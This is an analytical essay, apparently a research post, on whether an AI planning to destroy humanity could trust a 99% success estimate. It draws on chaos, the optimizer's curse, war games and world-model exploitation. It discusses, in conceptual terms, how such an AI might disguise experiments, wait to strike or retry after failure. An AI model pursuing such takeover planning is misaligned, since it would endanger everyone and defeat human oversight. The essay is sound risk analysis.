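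Sokolsky compared the AI's task to building the first aeroplane rather than improving an existing one. Engineers in 1944 could design a new aircraft quickly because they had decades of experience to draw on, which the Wright brothers lacked. Sokolsky counted 27 years from the start of the brothers' work to the first mass-produced aeroplane. A commenter objected that some 200,000 aircraft had already served in the First World War, which would make it about 15 years. An AI would also depend on people to run its experiments and on a global supply chain to keep its computers working. Sokolsky predicted that it would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead. Sokolsky concluded that people would have much longer to respond than Yudkowsky suggested, but not that AI is safe.

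Several commenters answered that we already know the relevant laws of physics. They argued that people experiment because their simulations are too crude and take too much computing power, and that an AI with better software and far more computing power would not need to. The three fields give this little support. Meteorologists have known the basic equations of the atmosphere for over a century, and weapons designers knew a great deal of physics and still carried out more than 1,000 tests. Exact calculation usually takes too much computing power, so people use approximations and find out by experiment where those hold. A critic of the known-physics argument cited a calculation that Nvidia had used AI to cut from three hours to three seconds, at 94% accuracy. That is very useful for trying out ideas, but an engineer would want more accuracy before sending a chip to be manufactured.

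Knowing the physics doesn't seem to be necessary either, because AI weather models forecast so well by learning from data. Physics would also be of little use for predicting how a parliament responds to an emergency.

Another commenter pointed out that people who discover something by trial and error often see afterwards how they could have worked it out in advance. Someone replied that this is true of nearly every software bug, yet nobody can build large software systems without testing them. I find both points persuasive.

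 A more intelligent designer should need fewer trials, but needing fewer is different from needing none.

Commenters also suggested that an AI could run its experiments faster than people do, or disguise them as useful research. Protein design supports this, since a laboratory can test hundreds of designs in one batch and has ordinary reasons to do so. Sokolsky's figure of 30 years also looks too long for this kind of work. In 2022 Sokolsky stressed how far AI was from designing useful proteins, and four years later general-purpose models were doing it with a laboratory's help. But some experiments can't be sped up or easily hidden. Forecasters need a whole winter to check their winter forecasts, and a full nuclear test is very hard to conceal. An AI might secretly test many separate steps, but it couldn't observe how people respond to an open attack without launching one.

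The strongest reply to Sokolsky's argument is that a plan may need no new technology, which would make the long history of inventions irrelevant. Sokolsky answered that people could already carry out such plans, so AI would add only somewhat to the danger. That seems too quick, because an AI might be more capable and more willing than the people who could try. But even if each step uses familiar tools, nobody has tried the combination or seen how the world responds to it. The reply therefore makes a fast takeover more plausible but doesn't justify putting its chance of success at 99%.

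### Learning without practice

Thane Ruthenis's *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* makes a more general case against the need for trial and error. Ruthenis starts by asking what a useful rule of thumb is. It says that in a certain environment, a certain action tends to achieve a certain goal. To work out such a rule, you need to know how the environment works and what you want:

best action = *f*(environment, goal).

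The formula has no term for practice. Practice helps only by revealing how the environment works, so somebody who already knew that would learn nothing from practising. A person who hears the rules of noughts and crosses for the first time can see that the centre square is a good opening move without playing hundreds of random games. On this view, a superintelligence could do the same in much more complicated settings.

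Critics replied that the hard part is finding out how the environment works. One argued that no amount of intelligence could make someone an expert on a particular pinball machine from a photograph, because the table has small bumps and the bumpers are worn. Ruthenis answered that sensors could measure the table without anyone playing a game. Ruthenis added that engineers could in principle build a working rocket on the first try by studying its physics in small experiments without rockets, but rarely do because it would cost too much. Another critic noted that the essay gives no example of a major physical technology that people developed without practical experience.

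Ruthenis is right that information can come from many places. The weapons laboratories learn a lot from experiments on parts, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, found patterns in existing data that people had missed. Ruthenis uses AlphaFold to argue that existing data may settle far more questions than we realise. But AlphaFold did not need new experiments because it was trained on well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring.

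Experiments help people find a good action, but they also show whether people have understood the situation correctly, which the formula leaves out. An AI that correctly worked out from books and sensor data how the world would respond to its plan might succeed at the first attempt. But before the attempt, it would be hard to distinguish from an AI that had reasoned just as carefully and made one serious mistake, because both could report a 99% chance of success. This problem doesn't arise in noughts and crosses, where a simulation of the rules captures the whole environment.

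### Projects that allow only one try

Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that careful plans can go badly when nobody can repeat them, and that humanity may get only one real try at aligning a superintelligence, meaning making it want what people would want it to want. Researchers can practise on weaker AIs, but only on ones that couldn't kill everyone if something went wrong. A superintelligence will differ from those in that respect, and probably in many others.

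The essay's main example is Mars Observer, an $813 million NASA probe launched in September 1992. Controllers lost contact with it after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine system started up. No test on Earth had reproduced eleven months in space, although NASA knew the physics, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers. The investigators also criticised the project for relying too much on equipment designed for satellites orbiting the Earth, which was the same mistake as trusting a simulation far from the cases used to validate it.

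Yudkowsky says that statistics cannot give solid guarantees for a space probe, because the tests don't reproduce the conditions of the mission. An AI making its first takeover attempt would have a similar problem. It could study people, run simulations and rehearse some of the steps, but only while people weren't yet fighting for their lives, so 10,000 simulated rollouts couldn't give it a solid guarantee either.

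The essay's account of Viking 1 also suggests that an AI might be unable to correct its mistakes along the way. Engineers designed the Mars lander to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and the lander could never receive another. An AI's fallback plans could similarly fail if the first thing to go wrong is something it needs to carry them out.

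One-shot projects do sometimes succeed, however. The James Webb Space Telescope had 344 parts or steps whose individual failure could have ruined the mission, and after its launch in 2021 everything essential worked. If the failures were independent, a 99% chance of overall success would have required each part or step to work about 99.997% of the time. The success is less surprising because engineers had spent years testing the parts and practising the unfolding on the ground, but we can't tell from one success whether the chance had been 99% or 80%. The telescope also had no opponents trying to make it fail, whereas an AI trying to destroy humanity would.

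Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay said that the real disagreement is about how much people can learn from earlier, safer attempts. Several accepted that there will be a first critical try but expected work on weaker AIs to help a great deal. The same question applies to the AI, whose first attempt would depend less on untested predictions if dealing with people in ordinary life taught it most of what it needs to know about people in a crisis. In one respect the AI may be better prepared than humanity, because it would have an enormous written record of how people behave, including in wars and disasters, while people still understand rather little of what goes on inside AI systems.

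The consequences of failure also differ. If people fail to align a superintelligence and it kills everyone, they can't try again. If an AI fails to take over, people may shut it down, but another AI or a surviving copy could try later. With a 10% chance of success each time, seven independent attempts would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. People would learn from each failure and strengthen their defences, so the real chance might be much lower. This is a reason to worry about repeated attempts, but it doesn't support a claim that a single attempt has a 99% chance of success. A failed attempt could still kill a great many people.

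The AI may also be able to choose when to act. Yudkowsky says that good engineers succeed at unforgiving projects mainly by attempting only those that are easy for them. People racing to build a superintelligence may not give themselves that choice, but an AI could wait until it was so much more powerful than its opponents that even a crude plan would work. At that point an estimate of 99% might be accurate despite large errors in its world model. But while it waited, people might discover its intentions or build a rival. The AI would also have to judge when it had become powerful enough, using a world model it had never tested against people fighting back.

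## Chaos, opponents and the problem of simulating oneself

An AI could know more physics, history and psychology than any person and still be unable to predict some of the things its plan depends on. Tiny errors in measuring the present can grow until they determine the outcome. A computer can't simulate the world in full detail faster than events happen if it is part of that world. And people may act differently once they learn what the AI expects them to do.

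### A game of pinball

Physicists call a system chaotic when small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how quickly they grow on a simplified pinball table. The table is flat and frictionless, with three round disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two is 5 cm. A ball bounces between the disks, and the player wants to keep it there as long as possible.

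Imagine two balls on parallel paths, a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at points where its surface faces in slightly different directions. These directions differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*, and the bounce doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

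*L* × 2*d*/*R* = (2 × 5/2) × *d* = 5*d*.

Every bounce multiplies the distance between the balls by at least five, so after *N* bounces they are at least 5^*N* × *d* apart. If they start one atom's width apart, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, they are at least 2.4 cm apart after 12 bounces. If one ball then hits the centre of a disk, the other misses that disk.

Better measurement helps surprisingly little:

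| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error exceeds a disk's radius |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm, about the thickness of a sheet of paper | 4 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 7 |
| A millionth of a millimetre | 11 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |

From the first row to the last, measurement becomes a million times more precise, but the forecast extends by only eight more bounces. Heninger and Johnson describe this as a logarithmic return, since each extra bounce requires another fivefold improvement in precision. At the scale of atoms, quantum mechanics also makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position is measured more precisely, which ruins the forecast after a similar number of bounces. A more intelligent forecaster would do no better, because the forecast is limited by measurement rather than by the difficulty of the geometry.

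### Steering instead of forecasting

Good pinball players still do very well. Heninger explains that they avoid the disks as much as they can, catching the ball with a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. Heninger takes this as evidence of a ceiling on skill, but critics drew nearly the opposite conclusion. One replied that professionals can play until they are too tired to continue, so we can infer almost nothing from the 12-bounce limit about how high they can score.

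Critics also pointed out that an agent can steer a system that it can't forecast. Nobody can predict which way a stick balanced on a fingertip will fall if the hand stays still, but with practice a person can keep it upright by watching it and moving. Engineers use fast magnetic controls in the same way to hold unstable plasma inside experimental fusion reactors. Sensitivity can even help, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect. A player who cared only about the score could also open the game machine and change the score directly.

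Another objection is that the argument proves too much. If planning requires prediction, and chaos makes prediction impossible, people can't plan either. But they plan all the time, by relying on the parts of the world that behave regularly. How well a superintelligence could plan depends on how many more regularities it could find. Humans may be far from the limits of prediction, as Sotala notes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*

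AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) discusses Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's argument that intelligence matters less over long periods. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose jobs involve longer-term goals. They concluded that people helped by narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence brings smaller gains where the world is chaotic, but doubts the conclusion because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

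I think the critics are right about ability, although steering, unlike forecasting, requires the agent to keep watching and acting. AI Impacts gives the example of controlling the weather by seeding clouds, which would need new adjustments every day. An AI that lost contact with a chaotic system would soon lose control of it. An opponent might also be steering the same system in another direction, which would make control much harder.

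Chaos rules out plans in which an AI makes a single remark to somebody and correctly foresees the long chain of events leading from it to human extinction. AI Impacts calls such plans ridiculous, but adds that few people's worries depend on them.

### What chaos does to a 99% estimate

An unpredictable event can still have a well-known probability, as a fair coin toss does. An AI could simulate the pinball 10,000 times, varying the starting position slightly each time, and find that the ball leaves on the left in 48% of runs. That figure might be very accurate even if no single run matched the real ball's path. But if the AI started every run from its one best measurement, in a model without random draws, it would get the same path 10,000 times and be certain which side the ball would leave on, even though its measurement wasn't precise enough to tell.

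If a plan works only when the ball leaves on the left, its chance of success is about 48%, and better forecasting can't raise that to 99%. A plan can have a 99% chance only if it avoids such events, steers them, or works however they turn out. So an AI that reports 99% implies that chaotic details hardly affect the outcome. It could support this by showing that its simulated success rate stays about the same when the starting conditions change.

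But even the odds can be unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson note that some chaotic systems can settle into any of several patterns of behaviour, depending on how they start, and that in others the pattern itself changes unpredictably. A society in a crisis might be like this if small early events decide whether people cooperate or panic. If the AI's rollouts all start from conditions that lead to cooperation, they could produce a consistent success rate that is wrong for a panic.

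### A computer inside the world it simulates

If the universe follows rules that a computer can calculate, a computer inside it can in principle work out the exact state of everything at a chosen moment, including itself. *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) shows this using a standard theorem about programs that can work with a complete description of themselves. A perfect simulation would have to include the computer running it, and that simulated computer would be running its own simulation, which would contain another computer, and so on without end. Wolpert's result means that this endless nesting doesn't rule out an exact simulation.

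The computer can't finish an exact simulation of the world at noon until after noon, however fast it is. If it finished by noon, its memory at noon would have to contain a complete description of the world at that moment, including the memory itself and everything outside it. This is impossible because a full copy of the memory would already fill it, leaving no room for the rest.

A forecast doesn't need that much detail. A map can show the town it is kept in because it leaves out nearly everything. Weather models run much faster than the weather by leaving out individual trees and gusts. They can also leave out the computers they run on, which have no noticeable effect on next week's rain. But an AI can't leave itself out so easily, because its later decisions are part of its plan.

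Suppose the real AI would run 10,000 rollouts before each of the plan's 20 steps. To simulate this faithfully in each of the 10,000 rollouts behind the 99% estimate, it would need 10,000 × 20 × 10,000 = 2 billion nested rollouts. The simulated AIs in those rollouts would also have to plan, which would take far more rollouts. At some level the AI has to replace the simulated version of itself with something simpler, such as a quick rule for guessing what it would do.

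This can work very well. A chess program relies on quick judgements of future positions instead of running a full copy of itself at every move it considers, and it still plays much better than any person. When an AI simulates a plan against humanity, the replacement could bias the estimate. The plan will look too difficult if the simulated AI is less clever than the real one, and too easy if the simulated AI never breaks down or misreads a situation. The AI would face the same difficulty in simulating any equally powerful AI that was helping to defend people.

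### Questions that a predictor must get wrong

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves that for any physical device that makes predictions, there is at least one yes-or-no question about the universe that it can't be guaranteed to answer correctly. The theorem formalizes an old puzzle in which a machine is asked, "Will your answer to this question be no?" Either answer is wrong. The theorem doesn't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics, and it holds even if the device has unlimited computing power or is given the right answer beforehand.

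The question can also be about something outside the device, as long as the device's answer affects it. Suppose an AI has to announce which of two doors a guard will watch tonight, and the guard always hears the announcement and watches the other door. No announcement can be correct, even if the AI understands the guard perfectly. If it kept its prediction secret, it could be right every time.

A second theorem concerns two predictors. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) illustrates it with Bob and Alice. Somebody asks Bob whether Alice will answer yes to her question, and asks Alice whether Bob will answer no to his. If Bob is right, they give the same answer. If Alice is right, they give different answers. So they can't both be right, however clever they are. More generally, two predictors that can be set up independently can't both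 be guaranteed to predict each other. An earlier version, proved in Wolpert's *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, is that no computer can be guaranteed to predict every outside system correctly before the event, provided an equally powerful computer could exist somewhere.

These results are narrower than they sound. Wolpert says in the 2007 paper that the limits are often irrelevant, because we usually care about particular questions, and for any one of them a device that answers it correctly could exist. The theorem about two predictors still allows a superintelligence to predict people who can't predict it. Both theorems also concern guaranteed correctness, which a forecaster who is right 99% of the time doesn't need. They rule out a predictor that is never wrong about anything, but they can't show whether a particular 99% estimate is too high.

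### Opponents who respond

Unlike falling rocks, people react to predictions about themselves. AI Impacts makes this point about financial markets, where traders find patterns and act on them, which tends to make the patterns disappear.

Suppose the AI announces that its plan has a probability *p* of success, and people prepare more seriously the higher that number is. In this invented example, the real probability of success is 0.9 − 0.6*p*. If the AI announces 99%, people prepare hard and the real chance falls to about 31%. If it announces 56%, the real chance is also about 56%, so the forecast is accurate once it accounts for its own effect. Wolpert notes in the 2007 paper that forecasts can account for their own effects, and that engineers have well-established methods for doing this.

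Sometimes, though, no announced estimate can be accurate. Suppose people ignore any figure up to 50%, which leaves the plan with a 90% chance of success, but mobilise fully if the figure is higher, which cuts the chance to 20%. Then every number the AI could announce is wrong. A secret estimate doesn't have this problem. So it matters whether the people in the AI's 10,000 rollouts had been told about the 99%. If they hadn't, the announcement may already have made the estimate out of date.

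Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. If a guard rolls a die every night to decide which of six rooms to check, an intruder hiding in one of them has at best a 5/6 chance of avoiding the check, however intelligent. Over ten nights the chance falls to about 16%. As with chaos, the AI could still have a 99% chance of succeeding if its plan didn't depend on what the guard did.

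People may be partly unpredictable for physical reasons too. AI Impacts reports that brain cells can behave chaotically, and argues that even a very accurate copy of somebody's brain would stop matching the original within about a second wherever the chaos matters. It suggests this could make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people by testing messages on simulated copies of them. But people manipulate one another without simulating brain cells, and a friend can often guess what you will order for lunch. AI Impacts also says that many kinds of behaviour remain predictable.

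Human experts have a mixed record at judging other people. In a list by the psychologist James Shanteau, which Sotala reproduces, weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters perform well, while intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and parole officers perform badly. Chess masters also face opponents, so opponents alone don't make expertise impossible. Shanteau attributes the difference largely to feedback, which weather forecasters get every day and an AI planning its first takeover attempt would mostly lack.

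### War games

In a war game, people play leaders or commanders in an invented conflict. A war game resembles a rollout, except that real people decide how the opponents respond. Armies use war games to test plans, so war games are a natural place to look for evidence about predicting a conflict.

In 2006 Dominic Johnson and colleagues asked 200 volunteers to play national leaders in a computer war game and predict where they would rank among the 200, according to a New Scientist article reposted on Daily Kos. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100th. Players who went to war expected on average to finish 60th, and those who avoided war expected to finish 75th. Both groups were overconfident, the attackers more so. The players who expected to do best tended to do worst. Men were more overconfident than women, but within each sex the researchers found no link between testosterone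 and expected performance.

The experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the attacks, since something else about the players could have led to both. The players were also volunteers with no real country at stake. Johnson's team was careful about this. The Decision Lab's *Overconfidence* quotes them as wanting to understand behaviour in war games "whether or not they also reflect real war". Still, the experiment is useful evidence that people can badly misjudge their chances against opponents even when the rules are simple.

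*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) describes a computer model of competing states in which overconfidence could be an advantage in war. An AI might therefore win many simulated conflicts and still overestimate its chances in each one.

A much larger war game shows how the people running a simulation can affect its result. In 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, which cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with live exercises. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. He avoided communications that the American side could intercept, attacked first, and sank 16 American ships in the simulation. The organisers restored the ships and continued under rules that restricted what the enemy could do, and the American side won. Van Riper, who had stepped down during the game, complained that the organisers had scripted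 the ending. Officials replied that thousands of troops were there to train, and that stopping so early would have wasted the exercise.

Continuing was reasonable for training, but it made the final victory poor evidence about a real war. The early defeat happened in the same simulation, so it doesn't prove that the attack would have worked at sea, but it does show that an independent opponent can find a strategy the planners hadn't prepared for. In the AI's rollouts, by contrast, its own world model determines what the defenders can do. If the simulated defenders never try anything the AI considers unreasonable, some of its 9,900 successes may be due to that restriction.

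The AI could assign a copy of itself to play the defenders as cleverly as possible. This would probably expose many weaknesses in the plan, and game-playing programs have become extremely strong by playing against themselves. But the rules of those games define every legal move. Van Riper was useful partly because his experience differed from that of the people who designed the American plan, whereas a copy of the AI would share the original's mistaken beliefs about what people can do.

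### Language models in a simulated crisis

An AI could also use a language model to play the people in its rollouts. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) tested how closely such a model's decisions match those of experts. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in an invented crisis with China near Taiwan. The teams first recommended how to respond and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then accidentally killed Chinese militia members, and the teams had to decide what to do next. They could choose from 21 actions across the two rounds.

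The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of six in the same game, with 80 simulated games for each set-up. The models broadly chose as the experts did. In both groups, China's attitude affected the decisions, and the weapon's accuracy made no significant difference. The match was weaker on individual actions, especially for the newer models. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These counts may overstate the match, because 48 human teams can be too few to detect a real difference.

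The models also made odd mistakes. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. The simulated advisers agreed with each other far too readily, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their decisions. An earlier US military attempt to replace human players with computer models produced more "rational" play and more use of nuclear weapons.

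The missing personalities matter a great deal for a 99% estimate, because a simulator can correctly predict what most leaders would do and still leave out the few who would act unusually. Suppose 5% of leaders would respond in a way that defeats the plan, and the plan has to get past ten independent leaders. The chance that at least one defeats it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A simulator that made all ten behave like typical leaders would leave out that 40% chance of failure.

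Current models are far more capable than these three and may imitate people much better. But even a perfect match with the experts would show only that a model can predict how experts play this game. Nobody knows whether the experts would act the same way in a real crisis, when they would be short of sleep and their decisions could kill people.

The AI might not need to predict people's decisions. A top chess program can be almost certain of beating a beginner without knowing which moves the beginner will make, and an AI that had waited until it was far stronger than humanity might be in the same position. But we trust the chess program because it has won a huge number of games under rules its opponent can't change. In a real conflict, people could do things that the AI hadn't included among their possible actions.

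## Why the best-looking plan is overestimated

An AI that wanted to destroy humanity would probably simulate many plans and report the estimated success rate of the best one. Because its world model has errors, it would overrate some plans and underrate others, and the overrated plans are more likely to rank first. The reported figure will therefore tend to be too high, even if the AI is no more prone to optimism than to pessimism. Similarly, if thirty equally good students take an exam, the top scorer was probably lucky and will probably do worse next time.

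Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*, which discusses analysts who advise companies on decisions such as how to develop an oil field. Even if an analyst's errors average out to zero for every option, a client who always takes the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average. The choice may still be a good one. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in a blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the mistake is to take the winning estimate at face value.

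Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. It also cites experiments in which groups of three or four bidders made some profit while groups of six or seven lost money, as we would expect if the winner's overestimate grows with the number of bidders.

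### Why choosing creates a bias

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Write *v* for a plan's real value and *V* for the AI's estimate of it. Let *c* be the plan the AI chooses, which has the highest estimate, and let *b* be the plan that is really best. Then

*V*_c − *v*_c ≥ *V*_c − *v*_b ≥ *V*_b − *v*_b.

The first step holds because the best plan's real value is at least as high as the chosen plan's, and the second because the chosen plan has the highest estimate. The last term is the AI's error on plan *b*, which averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. In that case, the error on the chosen plan averages at least zero, and more than zero if errors ever push another plan's estimate above the best plan's.

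The size of the overestimate depends on how many plans the AI compares and how noisy its estimates are. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed. A single error has a 99.93% chance of being below 3.2 standard deviations. The chance that all of 1,000 errors are below that is 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 50%, so the largest exceeds 3.2 standard deviations about half the time. On average, the largest error is 1.54 standard deviations for 10 errors, 2.51 for 100, and 3.24 for 1,000.

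Real differences between the plans weaken the effect, because the best plan then needs less luck to get the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler calculated this for three options. When all three are equally good, the average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. When each is better than the next by one standard deviation, the overestimate falls to 0.54, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. Their original paper gave the second figure as 0.22, but they corrected it in 2007 after a reader found an error in their simulation.

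### A thousand plans with even odds

Percentages are awkward for this calculation because an error can't push an estimate above 100%. Statisticians often use log-odds instead. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

log-odds = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, an 88% chance about 2, a 95% chance about 3 and a 99% chance about 4.6. Chances below 50% have negative log-odds. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so we can add an error of any size and convert the result back into a percentage.

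Suppose the AI compares a thousand plans, each with a real success probability of 50%. Its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. These errors are large but not absurd, since the average estimate is 50% and about two thirds of the estimates fall between 18% and 82%. The highest estimate will be about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, which gives log-odds of 3.24 × 1.5 = 4.86. The AI will therefore report about a 99% chance of success for a plan whose real chance is 50%.

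| Plans compared | Average largest error, in standard deviations | How good the best plan looks | Its real chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% | 50% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 98% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 99% | 50% |

Most of the damage comes early. Comparing ten plans is enough to turn 50% into 91%, and a capable AI could easily compare millions.

Suppose one of the thousand plans has a real 99% chance of working and the other 999 have a 50% chance. In log-odds, the good plan's estimate will be about 4.6, give or take 1.5, while the highest estimate among the others will be about 4.86. The AI will pick the good plan a little less than half the time, and its report would look much the same whether it picked that plan or one of the others.

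Overestimation caused by running too few rollouts is easy to fix. If a thousand plans each have even odds of success and get only 20 rollouts, the luckiest plan will typically succeed in about 17 of them, or 85%. A fresh batch of rollouts for that plan would bring the estimate back to about 50%, but it wouldn't remove any model error.

An AI that considers only one overall plan can still overestimate its chance of success, because it makes choices within the plan. Gelman describes this for decision trees, where someone picks the better-looking option at each branch and then averages over the whole tree. Suppose a 20-step plan has two options at every step, each with a real 97% chance of working, and the AI's estimate for each option is equally likely to be 95% or 99%. The higher of the two estimates is 99% three quarters of the time, and averages 98%. If the AI always picks the option with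 the higher estimate, the 20-step plan looks 67% likely to succeed on average, when its real chance is 54%. With five options at every step, it looks 80% likely.

### Correcting for the choice

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with a prior, which is what one would believe about a plan before simulating it. They call this "disciplined skepticism". Suppose the real log-odds of the plans follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *τ*, and the errors have standard deviation *σ*. Then Bayes' rule gives

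corrected estimate = *m* + *k* × (estimate − *m*), where *k* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²).

The AI should keep a fraction *k* of the difference between its estimate and the prior. If the estimates are very noisy, *k* is close to zero and the corrected estimate stays near the prior. If they are very accurate, *k* is close to one and the correction barely changes the estimate.

In the example, all the plans really have even odds, so *τ* is zero, *k* is zero, and the correction takes the 99% all the way back to 50%. But the AI gets this answer only if it knows *m*, *τ* and *σ*. Here is what happens to the winning estimate of 4.86 under different assumptions:

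| Assumed noise (*σ*) | Assumed spread of real values (*τ*) | Assumed typical plan (*m*) | Share kept (*k*) | Corrected chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 50% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1% | 50% | 53% |

These are middle estimates, and averaging over the AI's remaining uncertainty would move some of them a few points towards 50%. The fourth row is the most worrying, because an AI that thinks its estimates are three times as precise as they are will still report 99% after applying the correction. The result also depends heavily on the prior. The last row differs from the third only in that the AI starts by assuming a typical plan has a 1% chance, and it ends up at 53% instead of 92%.

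The thousand estimates contain some of the missing information. Their variance should be about *τ*² + *σ*², so an AI that knows its noise is 1.5 can tell that noise explains all the variation and that the plans hardly differ. But the AI can't tell from the estimates alone how much of the variation is noise. It would have to compare earlier estimates with real outcomes, and it has no real outcomes for plans to destroy humanity. Ben-Haim raises the same difficulty in general terms by asking where the probability distributions would come from.

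Companies that run thousands of online experiments have this problem on a smaller scale, because they launch the features that tested best and then want to know how much those features really help. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a paper from Meta, that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior, perhaps especially after selection. Simulations in a 2026 version of the paper show that the standard correction works best when the prior matches reality exactly. With a prior centred on zero, it shrinks the estimates too much when the real effects are large. An AI that used a sceptical prior to shrink every estimate heavily would therefore underrate a plan that really was 99% likely to work.

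The correction can change which option the AI should choose if some estimates are noisier than others, but it leaves their order unchanged if all are equally noisy. A commenter on the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine may be wrong by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest is 60. The box labeled 60 looks best, but each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins.

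A count of 9,900 successes in 10,000 rollouts is normally a raw estimate, with no correction for choosing the plan.

### When plans share the same errors

The example's thousand errors were independent, which is unrealistic because every plan might rely on the same beliefs about how governments behave. Smith and Winkler point out that estimates often share elements in this way and that positive correlation reduces the optimizer's curse. An error that raises every estimate equally doesn't change which plan looks best.

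Each error has a part that all the plans share and a part specific to one plan. Only the plan-specific part affects which plan is chosen. If the correlation between errors is *r*, the standard deviation of that part is 1.5 × √(1 − *r*). On average, the best-looking of the thousand plans looks about 97% likely to succeed if the correlation is 0.5, and about 82% likely if it is 0.9.

This doesn't make the 99% more trustworthy, because comparing plans can't reveal an error they all share. With a correlation of 0.9, a shared error of one standard deviation would make the best plan look 95% likely to succeed if the error were upwards and 53% likely if it were downwards. Correlation reduces the predictable bias but makes the estimate depend more on whether the AI's common assumptions are right.

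To check for errors specific to one plan, the AI could build a second world model and use it only to test the winning plan. If the second model's errors were independent of the first's, its estimate for the winning plan in the original example would average 50% instead of 99%. But the two models could have the same gaps, and the test works only once or twice. If the AI keeps changing its plan until both models' estimates are high, it is selecting for the second model's errors too.

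### Planners that find the flaws

A world model is usually least accurate far from its training data, which makes the curse worse. Suppose 990 of the thousand plans are familiar and their estimates have a noise of 0.5, while ten are strange and have a noise of 3. Every plan actually has a 50% chance of success. The best familiar plan will look about 83% likely to succeed and the best strange one about 99%, so the AI will nearly always choose a strange plan.

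Many planners make a small change to a plan, keep it if the simulated result improves, and repeat this thousands of times. A change can improve the simulated result because it would help in the real world or because it takes advantage of a mistake in the world model, and the planner keeps both kinds. Reinforcement learning researchers call taking advantage of the model's mistakes "model exploitation".

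*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives a well-known example. It describes a program trained to play a version of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The program practised entirely inside a world model, a simulation of the game learned from recordings of random play. In early experiments, it found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. After training in the least random version of the world model, the program averaged 2,086 in simulation but 193 in the real game, less than the 210 averaged by random play.

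Exploitation doesn't explain that whole gap, because the monsters in that version failed to shoot no matter what the player did. Even a program that had not searched for flaws would have scored well. Ha and Schmidhuber also found that adding randomness to the world model made the flaws harder to exploit. At the best setting, the program averaged 918 in simulation and 1,092 in the real game.

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent world models on simulated robot tasks such as opening a door. The planner looked for actions whose predicted result most resembled a picture of the goal. It solved 45 of 112 tasks. In all 67 failures, it had considered at least one plan whose predicted result scored at least as well as that of a solution known to work. When the researchers made the search four times larger, the predicted results improved on 108 of the 112 tasks,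 but the planner solved only 43.

The scoring rule was sound, since it ranked a success above a failure 94% of the time when applied to what really happened. It did so only 54% of the time when applied to the world model's predictions, which is hardly better than guessing. The researchers also had the robot perform the average of 30 recorded demonstrations on 168 new tasks, without using the world model, and it solved 127. When they used the model to choose among demonstrations, the robot solved at most 87.

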